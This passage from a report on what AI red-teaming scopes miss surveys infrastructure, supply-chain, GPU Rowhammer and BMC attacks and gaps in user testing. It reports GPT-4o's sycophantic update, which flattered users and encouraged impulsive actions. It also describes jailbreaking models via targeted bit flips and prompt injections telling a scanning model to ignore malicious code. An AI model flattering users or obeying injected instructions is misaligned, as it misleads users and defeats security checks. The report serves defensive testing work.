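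Oligo scores the TensorRT-LLM flaw 9.3 out of 10, which counts as critical, while NVIDIA scores it 8.8, according to Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-23254* (2025). GCVE (2025) reproduces NVIDIA's statement that an attacker needs local access to the server. NVIDIA lists every version before 0.18.2 as affected.

Oligo also counts vLLM's flaw as fixed in May 2025, because a newer, safe engine had become the default. But in MITRE's *Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in vLLM Multi-Node Cluster Configuration* (2025), vLLM's maintainers rate the flaw 8.0 and say they "decided not to fix this issue" in the old engine. They advise anyone who still runs that engine across several machines to use a secure network, so the company has to protect the network itself. A tester who sees vLLM listed as fixed needs to ask which engine the company runs.

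Modular patched its server in June 2025. When Oligo published, SGLang's fixes were still incomplete and Microsoft had not patched its research project Sarathi-Serve. In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, reported the same unsafe use of pickle in two parts of SGLang. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. CERT/CC reported another instance on 16 July, in *SGLang contains a vulnerable pickle deserialization vulnerability through the expert-parallel subsystem* (2026). At that date no patch was available, and the maintainers had not responded.

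### The container

Containers on the same machine usually share its operating system, so a flaw in the software that sets them up can let a program escape its container. On AI servers, that software often includes NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects containers to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run models. A model gives the same answers whether the installed version of the toolkit is vulnerable or safe.

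Researchers at the cloud-security company Wiz reported such a flaw to NVIDIA on 17 May 2025, at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, an attacker who could run a container on a vulnerable machine could take full control of that machine. On a cloud service where customers share GPUs, this would expose other customers' data and models. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of known flaws, NVIDIA confirms the problem and rates it critical, with a score of 9.0.

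NVIDIA published its bulletin on 15 July, 59 days after the report, and Wiz released the details two days later. An advisory from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, cites NVIDIA's bulletin in listing the fixed versions as Container Toolkit 1.17.8 and GPU Operator 25.3.1. Wiz lists GPU Operator 25.3.1 as vulnerable, but NVIDIA's list of vulnerable versions ends at 25.3.0. CISA had recorded no exploitation of the flaw by 18 July.

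A machine could be vulnerable without being exposed to the internet, so a penetration test limited to external scans would have missed the flaw. Wiz had already disclosed a similar escape from the same toolkit in 2024. Wiz advises companies that host several customers to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which doesn't share the host's operating system.

### Libraries and package sources

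A library can endanger a server if it is an old version with flaws that attackers know about, or a new release containing code that an attacker has added. The library usually still works in both cases, so the assistant's replies don't reveal the problem.

Microsoft's red team found that an AI application for processing video used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a widely used video tool, which allowed server-side request forgery. In this type of attack, an outsider gets a server to send requests to internal systems that the outsider can't reach directly. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that a malicious video file could have given an attacker access to internal resources and higher privileges. The application's developers updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment with no network access, which would also limit the damage from similar flaws in the future. The paper gives no severity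 score or exact date, and Microsoft, which both found and fixed the flaw, is the only source for the case.

LiteLLM is an example of the opposite danger. This open-source library lets an application send requests to models from many providers through one interface, and NetSPI's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) puts its downloads at 95 million in a month. On 24 March 2026 at 10:39 UTC, a malicious version, 1.82.7, appeared on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages. Version 1.82.8 followed soon afterwards. FutureSearch, the company that first alerted PyPI, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the release stole credentials and spread to Kubernetes clusters, which are groups of machines that run containers. Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026) reports that it also installed a backdoor.

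In *Security Townhall Updates*, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), confirm that both versions were malicious and say they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. At the average rate for the month, there would have been about 88,000 downloads in that time. Many of these would have been older versions, so far fewer machines probably received the malicious code.

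LiteLLM believes the attack came through Trivy, a security scanner it ran while building its releases. METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident* repeats this explanation and adds that customers who used the official Docker image were safe, because the image installs only specified versions of each package. On 30 March, according to its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, from a rebuilt release process with isolated environments.

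### Logs and databases

An assistant's logs may hold customers' full conversations and keys the software uses. The typical flaw is a setting that leaves the database holding those logs open. A tester's prompt might add a line to the log, but the assistant's reply won't reveal who can read the log.

In January 2025, Wiz examined the internet-facing systems of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose R1 model had just attracted worldwide attention. Most of the around 30 internet addresses Wiz found looked harmless, but "within minutes" it also discovered a database that required no password and gave anyone who reached it full control. The database contained more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including chat histories and secret keys. Wiz called the risk critical but didn't give it a numerical score.

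DeepSeek promptly closed the database after Wiz reported it. Fortune (2025) based its coverage of the exposure on Wiz's account, so the details come from a company that sells protection against such mistakes. Wiz says it did no more than list what the database held, and it is unclear from its account whether anyone else had accessed the database earlier.

### Suppliers with access

Suppliers sometimes need real accounts on a company's systems. An account may give its holder more access than they need, or the supplier's own security may be weaker than the company's. Testing the model with prompts can't reveal either problem, because the model can't detect whether the person using a valid account should have it.

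In April 2026 a small group gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, a cybersecurity model that Anthropic had closely restricted. One member was a contractor for Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Fortune (2026). The group also guessed the model's location, using information that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group gained access on the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws in software.

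Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments" and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. Bloomberg reported that the group hadn't used the model for cyberattacks but still had access to it. The model's ability to refuse harmful requests had no effect on who could send it requests.

### Were these scoping failures?

The table applies the three questions from the start of the report to each case. The answers for ShadowMQ and the NVIDIA flaw vary by company because many companies use the affected products.

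| Case | Outside the scope? | Would a test have found it? | Did no other test cover it? | Scoping failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's video application | No | Yes, one did | No | No |
| DeepSeek's database | Unknown | Almost certainly | Unknown | Possible |
| NVIDIA Container Toolkit | Varies | Unlikely before the bulletin, easily after it | Varies | Possible only after the bulletin |
| ShadowMQ | Varies | Probably, with a review of the source code | Varies | Possible for some companies |
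| LiteLLM, for its users | Unknown | Not the malicious code, but perhaps automatic installation | Unknown | Possible |
| Mythos Preview | Unknown | Probably | Unknown | Possible |

The public evidence doesn't prove that any of these cases was a scoping failure. Microsoft's was a success, because its team had permission to examine ordinary software as well as the model. A team limited to prompts would very probably have missed the FFmpeg flaw.

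DeepSeek's case answers the second question most clearly, because outsiders found the database in minutes with a basic search. But the oldest log entries were only a few weeks old, so if DeepSeek opened the database that January, a penetration test the previous autumn would not have found it, even with every database in scope.

A yearly test could not have caught a malicious package that was available for 40 minutes, but testers could have checked whether a new release would reach the bank's servers without anyone approving it. They could also have run an assumed breach, starting with control of one library to see which credentials it could read. The bank would then have known in advance what damage a malicious release could do.

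Ordinary security testing should have caught DeepSeek's open database and Microsoft's outdated FFmpeg. It probably should have caught the contractor's access to Mythos Preview too, though few details are public. Automatic installation of new packages is also a familiar problem, and testers could find it without knowing that LiteLLM is used for AI.

The other two cases required some knowledge of AI systems. Any Python security specialist knows that pickle is dangerous, but a tester would have to know that large models run across several machines to think of looking for it on the connections between those machines. Finding the NVIDIA flaw took specialist research into GPU software, although Wiz exploited it with an old Linux technique. After the bulletin, testers could detect the flaw simply by comparing version numbers.

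None of the six cases required knowledge of how language models respond to prompts, unlike EchoLeak, where the attack worked partly because the model followed instructions in an email. An AI red team made up only of jailbreak specialists would therefore be poorly equipped to find any of the six. A security team could find most of them if it knew which AI software the bank runs and had permission to test it.

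### Different methods for different layers

Even a security team with permission may have tools that don't recognise AI software. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing the AI Agent* that many established scanners have no entries for new model servers. AI projects also number their versions irregularly. For example, the model server llama.cpp uses build numbers such as b7824, which a scanner expecting a format like 1.2.3 may misread.

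The researchers, who work at Tencent's Zhuque Lab, built an open-source tool called AI-Infra-Guard to deal with this. It divides an AI system into four layers and tests each differently.

| Layer | Example of a flaw | Evidence needed | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | A model server has no password | A recognisable sign, such as a version number or an exposed file | Fixed rules |
| Protocols and tools | A tool's description hides instructions to the model | An understanding of what the code or description means | A language model reads the code or calls the tool |
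| Agent behaviour | An agent reveals another customer's orders | The agent's responses in conversation | Another agent attacks it over several turns |
| Model | The model answers a harmful request in disguise | A success rate over many attempts | A large set of attacks, with a model as judge |

Yang and colleagues argue that a test is valid only if it can produce the kind of evidence the flaw requires. A fixed rule can detect an old version of a model server but can't show whether an agent will reveal its instructions. Reading the agent's code can't show this either, because the behaviour appears only in conversation. A single refused prompt is weak evidence of how often a model would refuse a thousand variations. Where several methods would work, the researchers recommend the one that uses the fewest resources. A language model could look for an open server, for example, but it would be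 slower and less consistent than a fixed rule.

The infrastructure scanner has 1,443 vulnerability rules for 75 AI components. Of these rules, 87 match a component's name regardless of its version, so they can flag an installation that its owner has already fixed. The scanner also treats the label "latest" as the highest possible version. If the bank installed a "latest" copy a year ago and never updated it, the rules that check for old versions would not flag it. The scanner identifies software from its replies to web requests, so it would probably miss something like NVIDIA's toolkit, which sets up containers and doesn't answer such requests.

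When testing agents, the tool looks for hard evidence where it can. To check for request forgery, the type of flaw Microsoft found in its video application, it tries to get the agent to fetch a page containing a secret marker, and reports a flaw only if the marker comes back. It stops looking for a type of flaw once it has confirmed one instance, which saves money, but its report may understate how many there are. The language model that reads code also needs protection, since a malicious package could contain a prompt injection telling it to ignore the danger.

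Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their rule counts describe "*scope*, not effectiveness". They report measured results only for the part of the tool that examines "skills", which are packages of instructions and code that people install to extend an agent. They ran this scanner with nine language models on a benchmark of 5,520 cases drawn from 62,652 skills in online marketplaces. Depending on the model, the scanner caught 94.9% to 99.7% of the dangerous skills and wrongly flagged 1.2% to 18.7% of the harmless ones.

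Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall score, catching 99.7% of dangerous skills and wrongly flagging 6.6% of harmless ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught 96.4% and wrongly flagged only 1.2%. If the bank checked 1,000 skills and 10 were dangerous, Claude would probably catch all 10 but raise about 65 false alarms, while Gemini would raise about 12 and might miss one dangerous skill. The choice depends on how many false alarms the bank's staff have time to investigate. The same laboratory built both the scanner and the benchmark, so the scanner may perform worse on skills that someone else collected.

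AI-Infra-Guard is the only open-source tool that covers all four layers, according to the researchers' own comparison. Microsoft's PyRIT and three similar tools attack models and agents but don't check infrastructure. Covering every layer doesn't cover the paths between them, however. Yang and colleagues list coordination between the layers as future work, such as using the results of an infrastructure scan to plan attacks on an agent. For now, the bank's testers would have to work out whether an attacker could get in by combining a weak server with an easily manipulated agent.

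## What do tests miss in firmware and hardware?

The lowest of AI-Infra-Guard's four layers is software. Below it are the server's chips, memory and the firmware that controls them. None of the published exercises compared earlier describes testing these components. Osborne (2026) writes in *AI's hidden attack surface* that enterprise AI security has focused on the application layer for years.

### Beneath the operating system

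The bank's assistant depends on several things that the server's operating system doesn't fully control:

- Graphics memory holds the model's weights while a GPU runs the model.
- Device firmware starts and controls parts such as the motherboard and the network card.
- The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on the motherboard, which administrators use to run the server from a distance.

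The baseboard management controller (BMC) has its own processor, memory and operating system. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026), presented at the security conference Black Hat, explains that the BMC starts before the server does and keeps running when the server is off. Anyone who logs in to the BMC can send keystrokes to the server, choose what it boots from and update its firmware. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server built for AI, relies on a BMC.

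The usual remedy for a compromised server is to wipe the disk and reinstall everything. This doesn't remove malicious code from the BMC, whose firmware is on a separate chip. A firmware update may not remove it either, since the BMC reports its own version and the malicious code can falsify that report. Moore gives the example of iLOBleed, malware found in HPE's controllers in 2021, which faked the installation of updates and remained in place.

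Security software usually runs on the server's operating system and can't inspect a computer outside it. *A Historic First*, by the firmware security vendor Eclypsium, warns that antivirus programs therefore miss a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC).

### One flipped bit

Memory stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program reads one row repeatedly and very quickly, charge can leak from neighbouring rows and flip a bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, lets attackers change data they have no permission to touch. Researchers had studied it in ordinary computer memory since 2014. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to show it on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000, which is common in workstations and available in the cloud.

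The University of Toronto team caused only eight bit flips in the part of the memory they tested, but a single flip was enough to cut the accuracy of ResNet50, an image-recognition model, from 80.26% to 0.08%. The damage depended on which bit flipped. The model stored each weight as a 16-bit number, with five of the bits setting its scale. Changing the highest of those five from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.01 becomes about 655. Flips in the bits that set a weight's finer value barely changed the accuracy.

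The bank would soon notice a model that was almost always wrong, but it might miss a subtler change. *PrisonBreak* (2025), also co-written by the Toronto researchers, describes how to jailbreak language models with at most 25 targeted bit flips. A model could therefore pass every refusal test and later comply with harmful requests, even though nobody had altered the file the testers examined.

GPUHammer works only if the attacker can run programs on the same GPU as the victim and error correction is off. Error correction stores extra bits with the data so the hardware can repair one flipped bit or detect two. Turning it on stopped the attack but slowed machine-learning programs by 3–10% and used about 6% of the card's memory. Lin and colleagues found no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU, or on an RTX 3080. On their project page, they explain that they tested few cards because graphics memory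 is soldered in place, so each new sample means buying another card.

### The attacks of 2026

Three attacks announced in spring 2026 went from damaging a model to taking over the whole machine. GDDRHammer and GeForge gave an attacker control of the main processor's memory, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). Both worked only with the IOMMU off, as it often is by default. The IOMMU is a hardware feature that limits which memory a device can reach. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes a third attack that worked even with the IOMMU on. Error correction still stopped all three attacks.

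*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., August 2026) showed that error correction could fail too. With error correction off, the attack caused 73,000 to 378,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. With so many flips, two or three sometimes land close enough together to defeat the correction. A double flip crashes the GPU, but usually a few milliseconds too late to stop the attack. A triple flip can make the hardware "correct" the data to a wrong value without reporting an error.

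| Attack | What it added | What still stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | Flips in a graphics card's memory, enough to ruin a model | Error correction |
| GDDRHammer and GeForge (2026) | Control of the main processor's memory | Error correction or the IOMMU |
| GPUBreach (2026) | Control of the machine with the IOMMU on | Error correction |
| GPUThor (2026) | Control of the machine with error correction on | No single setting |

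The A6000 is the only card on which the GPUThor paper demonstrates the takeover with error correction on, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that it worked on all four. The researchers used the other three through a cloud provider that didn't let them turn error correction on, so a customer there couldn't have followed NVIDIA's advice to use it either.

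The A6000 takeover took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out. The team found 27 usable errors on the card, but only one worked with the IOMMU on. NVIDIA now recommends using both protections and watching for unusual memory errors, according to a summary by OSG (2026), a consortium that shares computing power for research. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem. GPUThor had no CVE number, so a scan for known flaws could easily miss it. If the bank had tested its servers in July and found error correction on, it could reasonably have concluded that Rowhammer was dealt with, but that conclusion would have been wrong a month later.

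None of this shows that the largest AI systems are vulnerable. The team saw no flips on the newer cards they tried or on cards with high-bandwidth memory, which is used in data-centre GPUs such as the A100 and H100. They argue that the A100's error correction would also fail against triple flips, but an attacker would first have to cause some.

### The management controller

In March 2025 Eclypsium disclosed CVE-2024-54085, a flaw in MegaRAC, the BMC firmware that AMI supplies to many server makers. An attacker who could reach the BMC, over the network or from the server itself, could take full control of it without a password. The attacker could then install ransomware, alter the firmware or permanently disable the motherboard. The Hacker News (2025) reported a severity score of 10.0, the maximum.

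On 25 June 2025, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, citing evidence of active exploitation. It was the first BMC flaw in the catalogue, according to Eclypsium. CISA named no attackers or victims, so outsiders can't tell whether any victim had excluded its BMCs from testing.

The danger depends heavily on who can reach the BMC. Moore scanned the internet and found 83,659 exposed BMCs, on servers of all kinds. A company may not know that its own are among them. Some BMCs share the server's network cable, so a network plan can show one machine where there are two. An external penetration test could find an exposed BMC quickly if its address was in scope.

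A second case, at the server maker Supermicro, shows the limits of checking version numbers. BMCs should install only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, but in January 2025 Supermicro disclosed a way around this check and released a fix. Researchers at the security firm Binarly got past the fix and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products. Supermicro released new fixes that September, and Binarly got past those too. Ivanov (2026) reports in *Have you patched?* that the fixes of January 2026 worked. For most of 2025, a tester who compared version numbers with Supermicro's advice could have called a vulnerable server safe.

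Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* explains that an attacker could exploit the last of these flaws by tricking an administrator into installing malicious firmware. That would give the attacker lasting control of the BMC and access to the server's operating system. When CISA assessed one of the September flaws that month, it knew of no exploitation, according to GCVE. Some weaknesses remain. Supermicro kept the same signing keys, and on one of the two motherboards Binarly examined, an attacker who already had full control of the BMC might be able to bypass the new checks.

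### Confidential computing

Confidential computing is meant to protect data even from the machine's owner. The processor encrypts data in memory while working on it and produces a signed statement that the protection is on. NVIDIA's version assigns each GPU to a single customer. Lin and colleagues say this blocks GPUHammer's attack on other customers' data, because the attacker and the victim no longer share memory.

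An attacker with physical access can also steal secret keys from a server. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that used a device costing under $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They recovered keys from Intel and AMD systems and could use them to make a GPU look protected when it wasn't. The attacker has to open the server and control its operating system, which a dishonest employee of the cloud host might manage but a remote customer could not.

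Intel and AMD both treat physical attacks of this kind as outside their threat models. A bank that buys confidential computing because it doesn't trust its host's staff would therefore be relying on it to stop attacks the chip makers have excluded. Some leaks may not need physical access. *GPUThor* (Lin et al.) cites 2025 research that found data could leak through the channels between the main processor and the GPU, even under confidential computing.

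### Who could test this layer?

Several companies could test parts of the hardware under the bank's assistant, but each has a different obstacle.

| Party | What it could test | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Its designs, firmware and any number of chips | It is judging its own product |
| Server maker | Complete machines, including other firms' firmware | It may not have the suppliers' source code |
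| Cloud host | The machines in use, their settings and the management network | A test may interrupt customers' work |
| AI developer with its own servers | Its machines and how it has configured them | It depends on suppliers for technical details and fixes |
| Customer such as the bank | At most, the GPU it rents | It owns none of the hardware and may control few settings |

A server maker doesn't necessarily need its supplier's source code to find flaws in the firmware. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team studied AMI's BMC firmware, extracted from a device, and found 18 flaws. The team developed nine working attacks and got from the BMC into the server's operating system. AMI then fixed the flaws for its other customers too. DEF CON's *Breaking BMC* (2023) dates the public presentation to August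 2023, so at least one major AI hardware supplier was testing this layer well before the attacks of 2025.

AI is also making the work easier for outsiders. Moore used language models to help analyse 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors and reported 123 confirmed findings. The models processed 38 billion tokens (pieces of text) in one month, half of them for large-scale measurement. However, Moore had the firmware files and nine physical servers to test on, which a cloud customer doesn't have.

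The bank's red team would struggle to begin testing. If the bank uses its model through an API, its testers can't run programs on the GPU. If it rents a GPU, they can run programs on it, but the BMC normally belongs to the host and should be on a network that customers can't reach. They would also need the host's permission. The host has good reason to refuse, because on the A6000 with error correction on, GPUThor crashed the GPU about once an hour, and within 18 hours the card had marked itself as defective.

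A rented server can also carry over malicious firmware from its previous user, as Eclypsium demonstrated in 2019 with BMC firmware on a cloud server. The new customer would not find it by testing its own software, and only the host could compare the BMC's firmware with a clean copy between customers.

### When is it sensible to leave hardware out?

For many companies, testing graphics memory for Rowhammer would be a poor use of money. The published GPU attacks are laboratory demonstrations, and the attacker must already be able to run programs on the card. The University of Toronto says the people most at risk from GPUHammer are those who manage cloud computing, not home users. Google paid only $600 for the report of GPUBreach, though it has paid $43,000 for serious flaws in its Chrome browser. heise online's *GPUBreach* takes this as a sign that Google didn't think the danger was great.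 However, the payment predates GPUThor, and GPUBreach didn't work against error correction.

Testing one card also reveals little about other cards. The A5000 in the GPUThor tests had about five times as many bit flips per gigabyte as the A4000, and memory chips can differ even between cards of the same type. Sampling a few machines is therefore much less reliable for finding a physical defect than for checking a software setting. A small company would probably learn more from testing its tools and credentials than from testing its hardware. It can reasonably exclude the hardware if it doesn't share a GPU with strangers or run untrusted programs on it, and if the host confirms that the recommended protections are on.

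This argument is weaker for BMCs, because attackers have exploited them and checking whether one is exposed to the internet takes little time. A company that owns its servers should at least include that check, even if it leaves detailed firmware analysis to others.

Developers of frontier models face attackers with far greater resources. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels by which attackers a developer could probably stop at each. The last column below applies these levels to scoping and is not part of RAND's scale.

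| Level | Attackers it should stop | Can the developer leave out firmware and hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Yes |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Usually, after checking for exposed BMCs |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Only in part, since an insider may reach the management network |
| 4 | Leading state-level hackers in their standard operations | No |
| 5 | The most capable of these on their highest-priority operations | No |

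At levels 4 and 5, four days of preparation or a $1,000 device would hardly deter an attacker, who could realistically get physical access by bribing a data-centre employee. Developers also can't recall weights once they are stolen. RAND recommends using confidential computing to protect weights in use, and having outside red teams realistically simulate the relevant attackers. A developer aiming for level 5 would need to let those teams open a server and attack the confidential computing itself, including by the physical means that Intel and AMD exclude.

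## What is missed when users and conditions of use are excluded?

Even a test that covered every component down to the firmware would hold constant some parts of the deployment context that vary in real use. One is the instructions written by the deployer, the organisation that builds a model into its product. The table gives examples for the bank's assistant.

| Condition | In a typical test | In real use |
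|---|---|---|
| Length of conversation | One question or a short script | Forty messages, or several conversations in a week |
| Language | English | Two languages in the same message |
| User's state and expertise | A calm tester who knows what to ask | A frightened customer who leaves out an important detail |
| Deployer's instructions | None, or the model developer's own | The bank's |
| Updates | One version | A changed model or new instructions every few weeks |
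| People who rely on the output | A grader who reads the reply | A customer who moves money because of it |

### Medical advice with and without real users

A medical trial published in 2026 by Bean and colleagues shows how much users and conditions of use can matter. Language models named the right medical condition 95% of the time when given complete patient descriptions written by doctors. People who used models in conversation to work out what was wrong got it right only 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

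In *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) split this gap into steps. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with single messages in patients' own words lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%, and spreading the exchange over several messages lowered it to 64%. They attribute the other 30 points to things outside the conversation, such as a person making the final decision. Better test questions could have exposed about half the gap, but exposing the rest required watching what people did with the answers. The split is rough because the size of each step depends on the order of the changes, and it comes from only one trial.

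Asking users for their opinion doesn't solve this problem. Raman and colleagues also describe a study of health workers who tested patients for conditions such as malaria. The workers preferred the notes they wrote with a model's help, but the model didn't make them better at choosing which patients to test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Users' approval also misled OpenAI when it updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version, which OpenAI released over 24 and 25 April 2025, flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

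OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that updates went through before release:

- automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness
- safety tests, mostly about harm by malicious users, with some questions on suicide and health
- hands-on sessions in which experienced staff judged how the model felt to use
- a trial with a small number of users, which measured things like thumbs-up ratings and how much they used the model

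OpenAI also ran red-team exercises, but only for frontier models and risky new products.

The automated test results were generally good, and users in the trial liked the update. Some of the expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI hadn't explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy (excessive flattery or agreement), and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. OpenAI decided to launch the update because of the positive response from users in the trial.

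OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have made the model sycophantic. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had rated thumbs-up. The trial then judged the update partly by the same kind of rating, so it was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

By OpenAI's own account, this case meets all three conditions for a scoping failure, unlike EchoLeak or DeepSeek's open database. The release tests did not cover sycophancy, a test for it would plausibly have found a change that was obvious within days, and no other programme covered it before launch. Poor judgement also contributed, because OpenAI's testers had warned it and it released the update anyway.

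After withdrawing the update, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It promised to let behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, block a launch even if the evidence was only qualitative. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight, invite some users to try certain updates early, and announce even subtle changes. Users had increasingly sought personal advice from the model over the previous year, but OpenAI hadn't made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

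Later measurements of real conversations show that sycophancy depends heavily on the subject. Willison (2026) quotes a study by Anthropic of people who asked Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A test that combined all subjects into one overall rate could miss the two subjects where the problem was worst.

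### Long conversations

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked better in short exchanges than in long ones, and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions wanting to die, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. A test that ended with the first reply would count this conversation as a success.

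OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance and mental health that October. The company reported more than 95% reliability in longer, more difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

OpenAI tested conversations of this kind again in 2026. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that, after an update, safe responses in long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases where someone might harm others. OpenAI also tested warning signs spread over separate conversations, which ChatGPT can now connect using short notes about earlier ones. In those tests, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

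These percentages don't show how often ChatGPT still fails, because OpenAI didn't publish the starting rates. If the percentages are relative, a 50% improvement could mean that the share of safe responses rose from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

### Conditions of use in the system cards of 2026

The system card for GPT-6 Astra includes tests based on conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the user's intent. OpenAI runs these tests with and without safety information from earlier chats. The card also includes six sets of tests for users under 18, covering subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance. Many of the examples come from difficult real conversations, so OpenAI warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use.

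Anthropic tests single messages and longer conversations separately, and the results can differ. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to harmful single messages somewhat more often than recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in longer conversations.

The deployer's instructions can also change the results. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 responded worse than earlier models in some discussions of suicide and self-harm. Anthropic largely dealt with this by updating the standing instructions on claude.ai, its own chat site. A company that builds a product on either model writes its own instructions, so it can't assume it has the same protection.

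These tests grade the model's replies and actions, but not what the customer decides to do after reading a reply. A large part of the gap in the medical trial arose at that stage.

### NIST's three levels of testing

NIST has tried to bring users into testing with its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. The *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) sets out three levels of testing. Model testing checks an application's claimed capabilities, red teaming puts it under stress, and field testing examines how people use it in ordinary life.

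*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. The tasks were deliberately harmless. One was to discuss television series without revealing the plot, another was to plan meals, and the third, called Pathfinder, was to plan trips. Plot spoilers stood in for private or dangerous information.

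Model testing of the meal planner used eight fixed prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs, including one from someone with a nut allergy. Red teamers tried to make the planner suggest forbidden ingredients or withhold harmless recipes. Field testers planned a meal to suit their own diet and could exchange as many messages as they liked. Assessors then annotated 508 dialogues from the pilot, and the human testers filled in questionnaires.

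NIST (2025) combined these judgements into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. It published three examples:

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | **2.88** | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | **4.29** |
| Meal planner | **6.30** | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each of the three levels produced the worst score for one of the applications, so leaving out any level would have hidden that application's worst result.

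In field testing, users' answers gave the television guide a risk score of 5 out of 10 on each of the questions about whether its information was helpful, complete and satisfying. NIST didn't ask the red teamers those three questions. The guide scored zero on whether it had revealed spoilers, so spoilers had little to do with its high score in field testing. The meal planner did worst on the fixed prompts, perhaps because they combined so many requirements. These included vegetarian diets, allergies and coeliac disease, and one prompt specified food that was as raw as possible. Someone planning their own dinner would rarely mention all of these.

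Three examples are too few to establish which level usually finds the most. NIST also warns against comparing the applications, since each had a different task. Field testing came closer to real use than the other levels, but the participants had an assigned task and knew they were in a test. They had no reason to confide in the application or depend on it for months.

### Public red teaming

Any adult living in the United States could join the pilot's online red-teaming exercise in September and October 2024, and 457 people enrolled (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025, *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*). The organisers wanted testers from many professions because a company's own team may be too uniform and may look for harms the company has defined instead of those its users would name.

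A second exercise took place that October at CAMLIS, a security conference. Two teams, drawn from the 30 highest scorers online, tested AI office software from four owners for six categories of risk. Choosing people who were good at breaking safeguards probably uncovered more flaws, but it also made the group less like the software's ordinary users.

The CAMLIS teams found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*. The government never published the study. Kennedy and colleagues describe the design of the exercises but don't list the failures, so outsiders can't check which of the 139 a company's own testers would have missed.

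A third exercise, with Singapore's media and technology regulator, tested for bias in nine languages and countries. Kennedy and colleagues report that the exercise provided data for new benchmarks, which could help developers test languages their own staff don't speak.

NIST also asked its red teamers whether they had seen harmful results outside the assigned scenario. Asking this is an easy way to learn what a scope has left out.

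### Forecasts compared with real use

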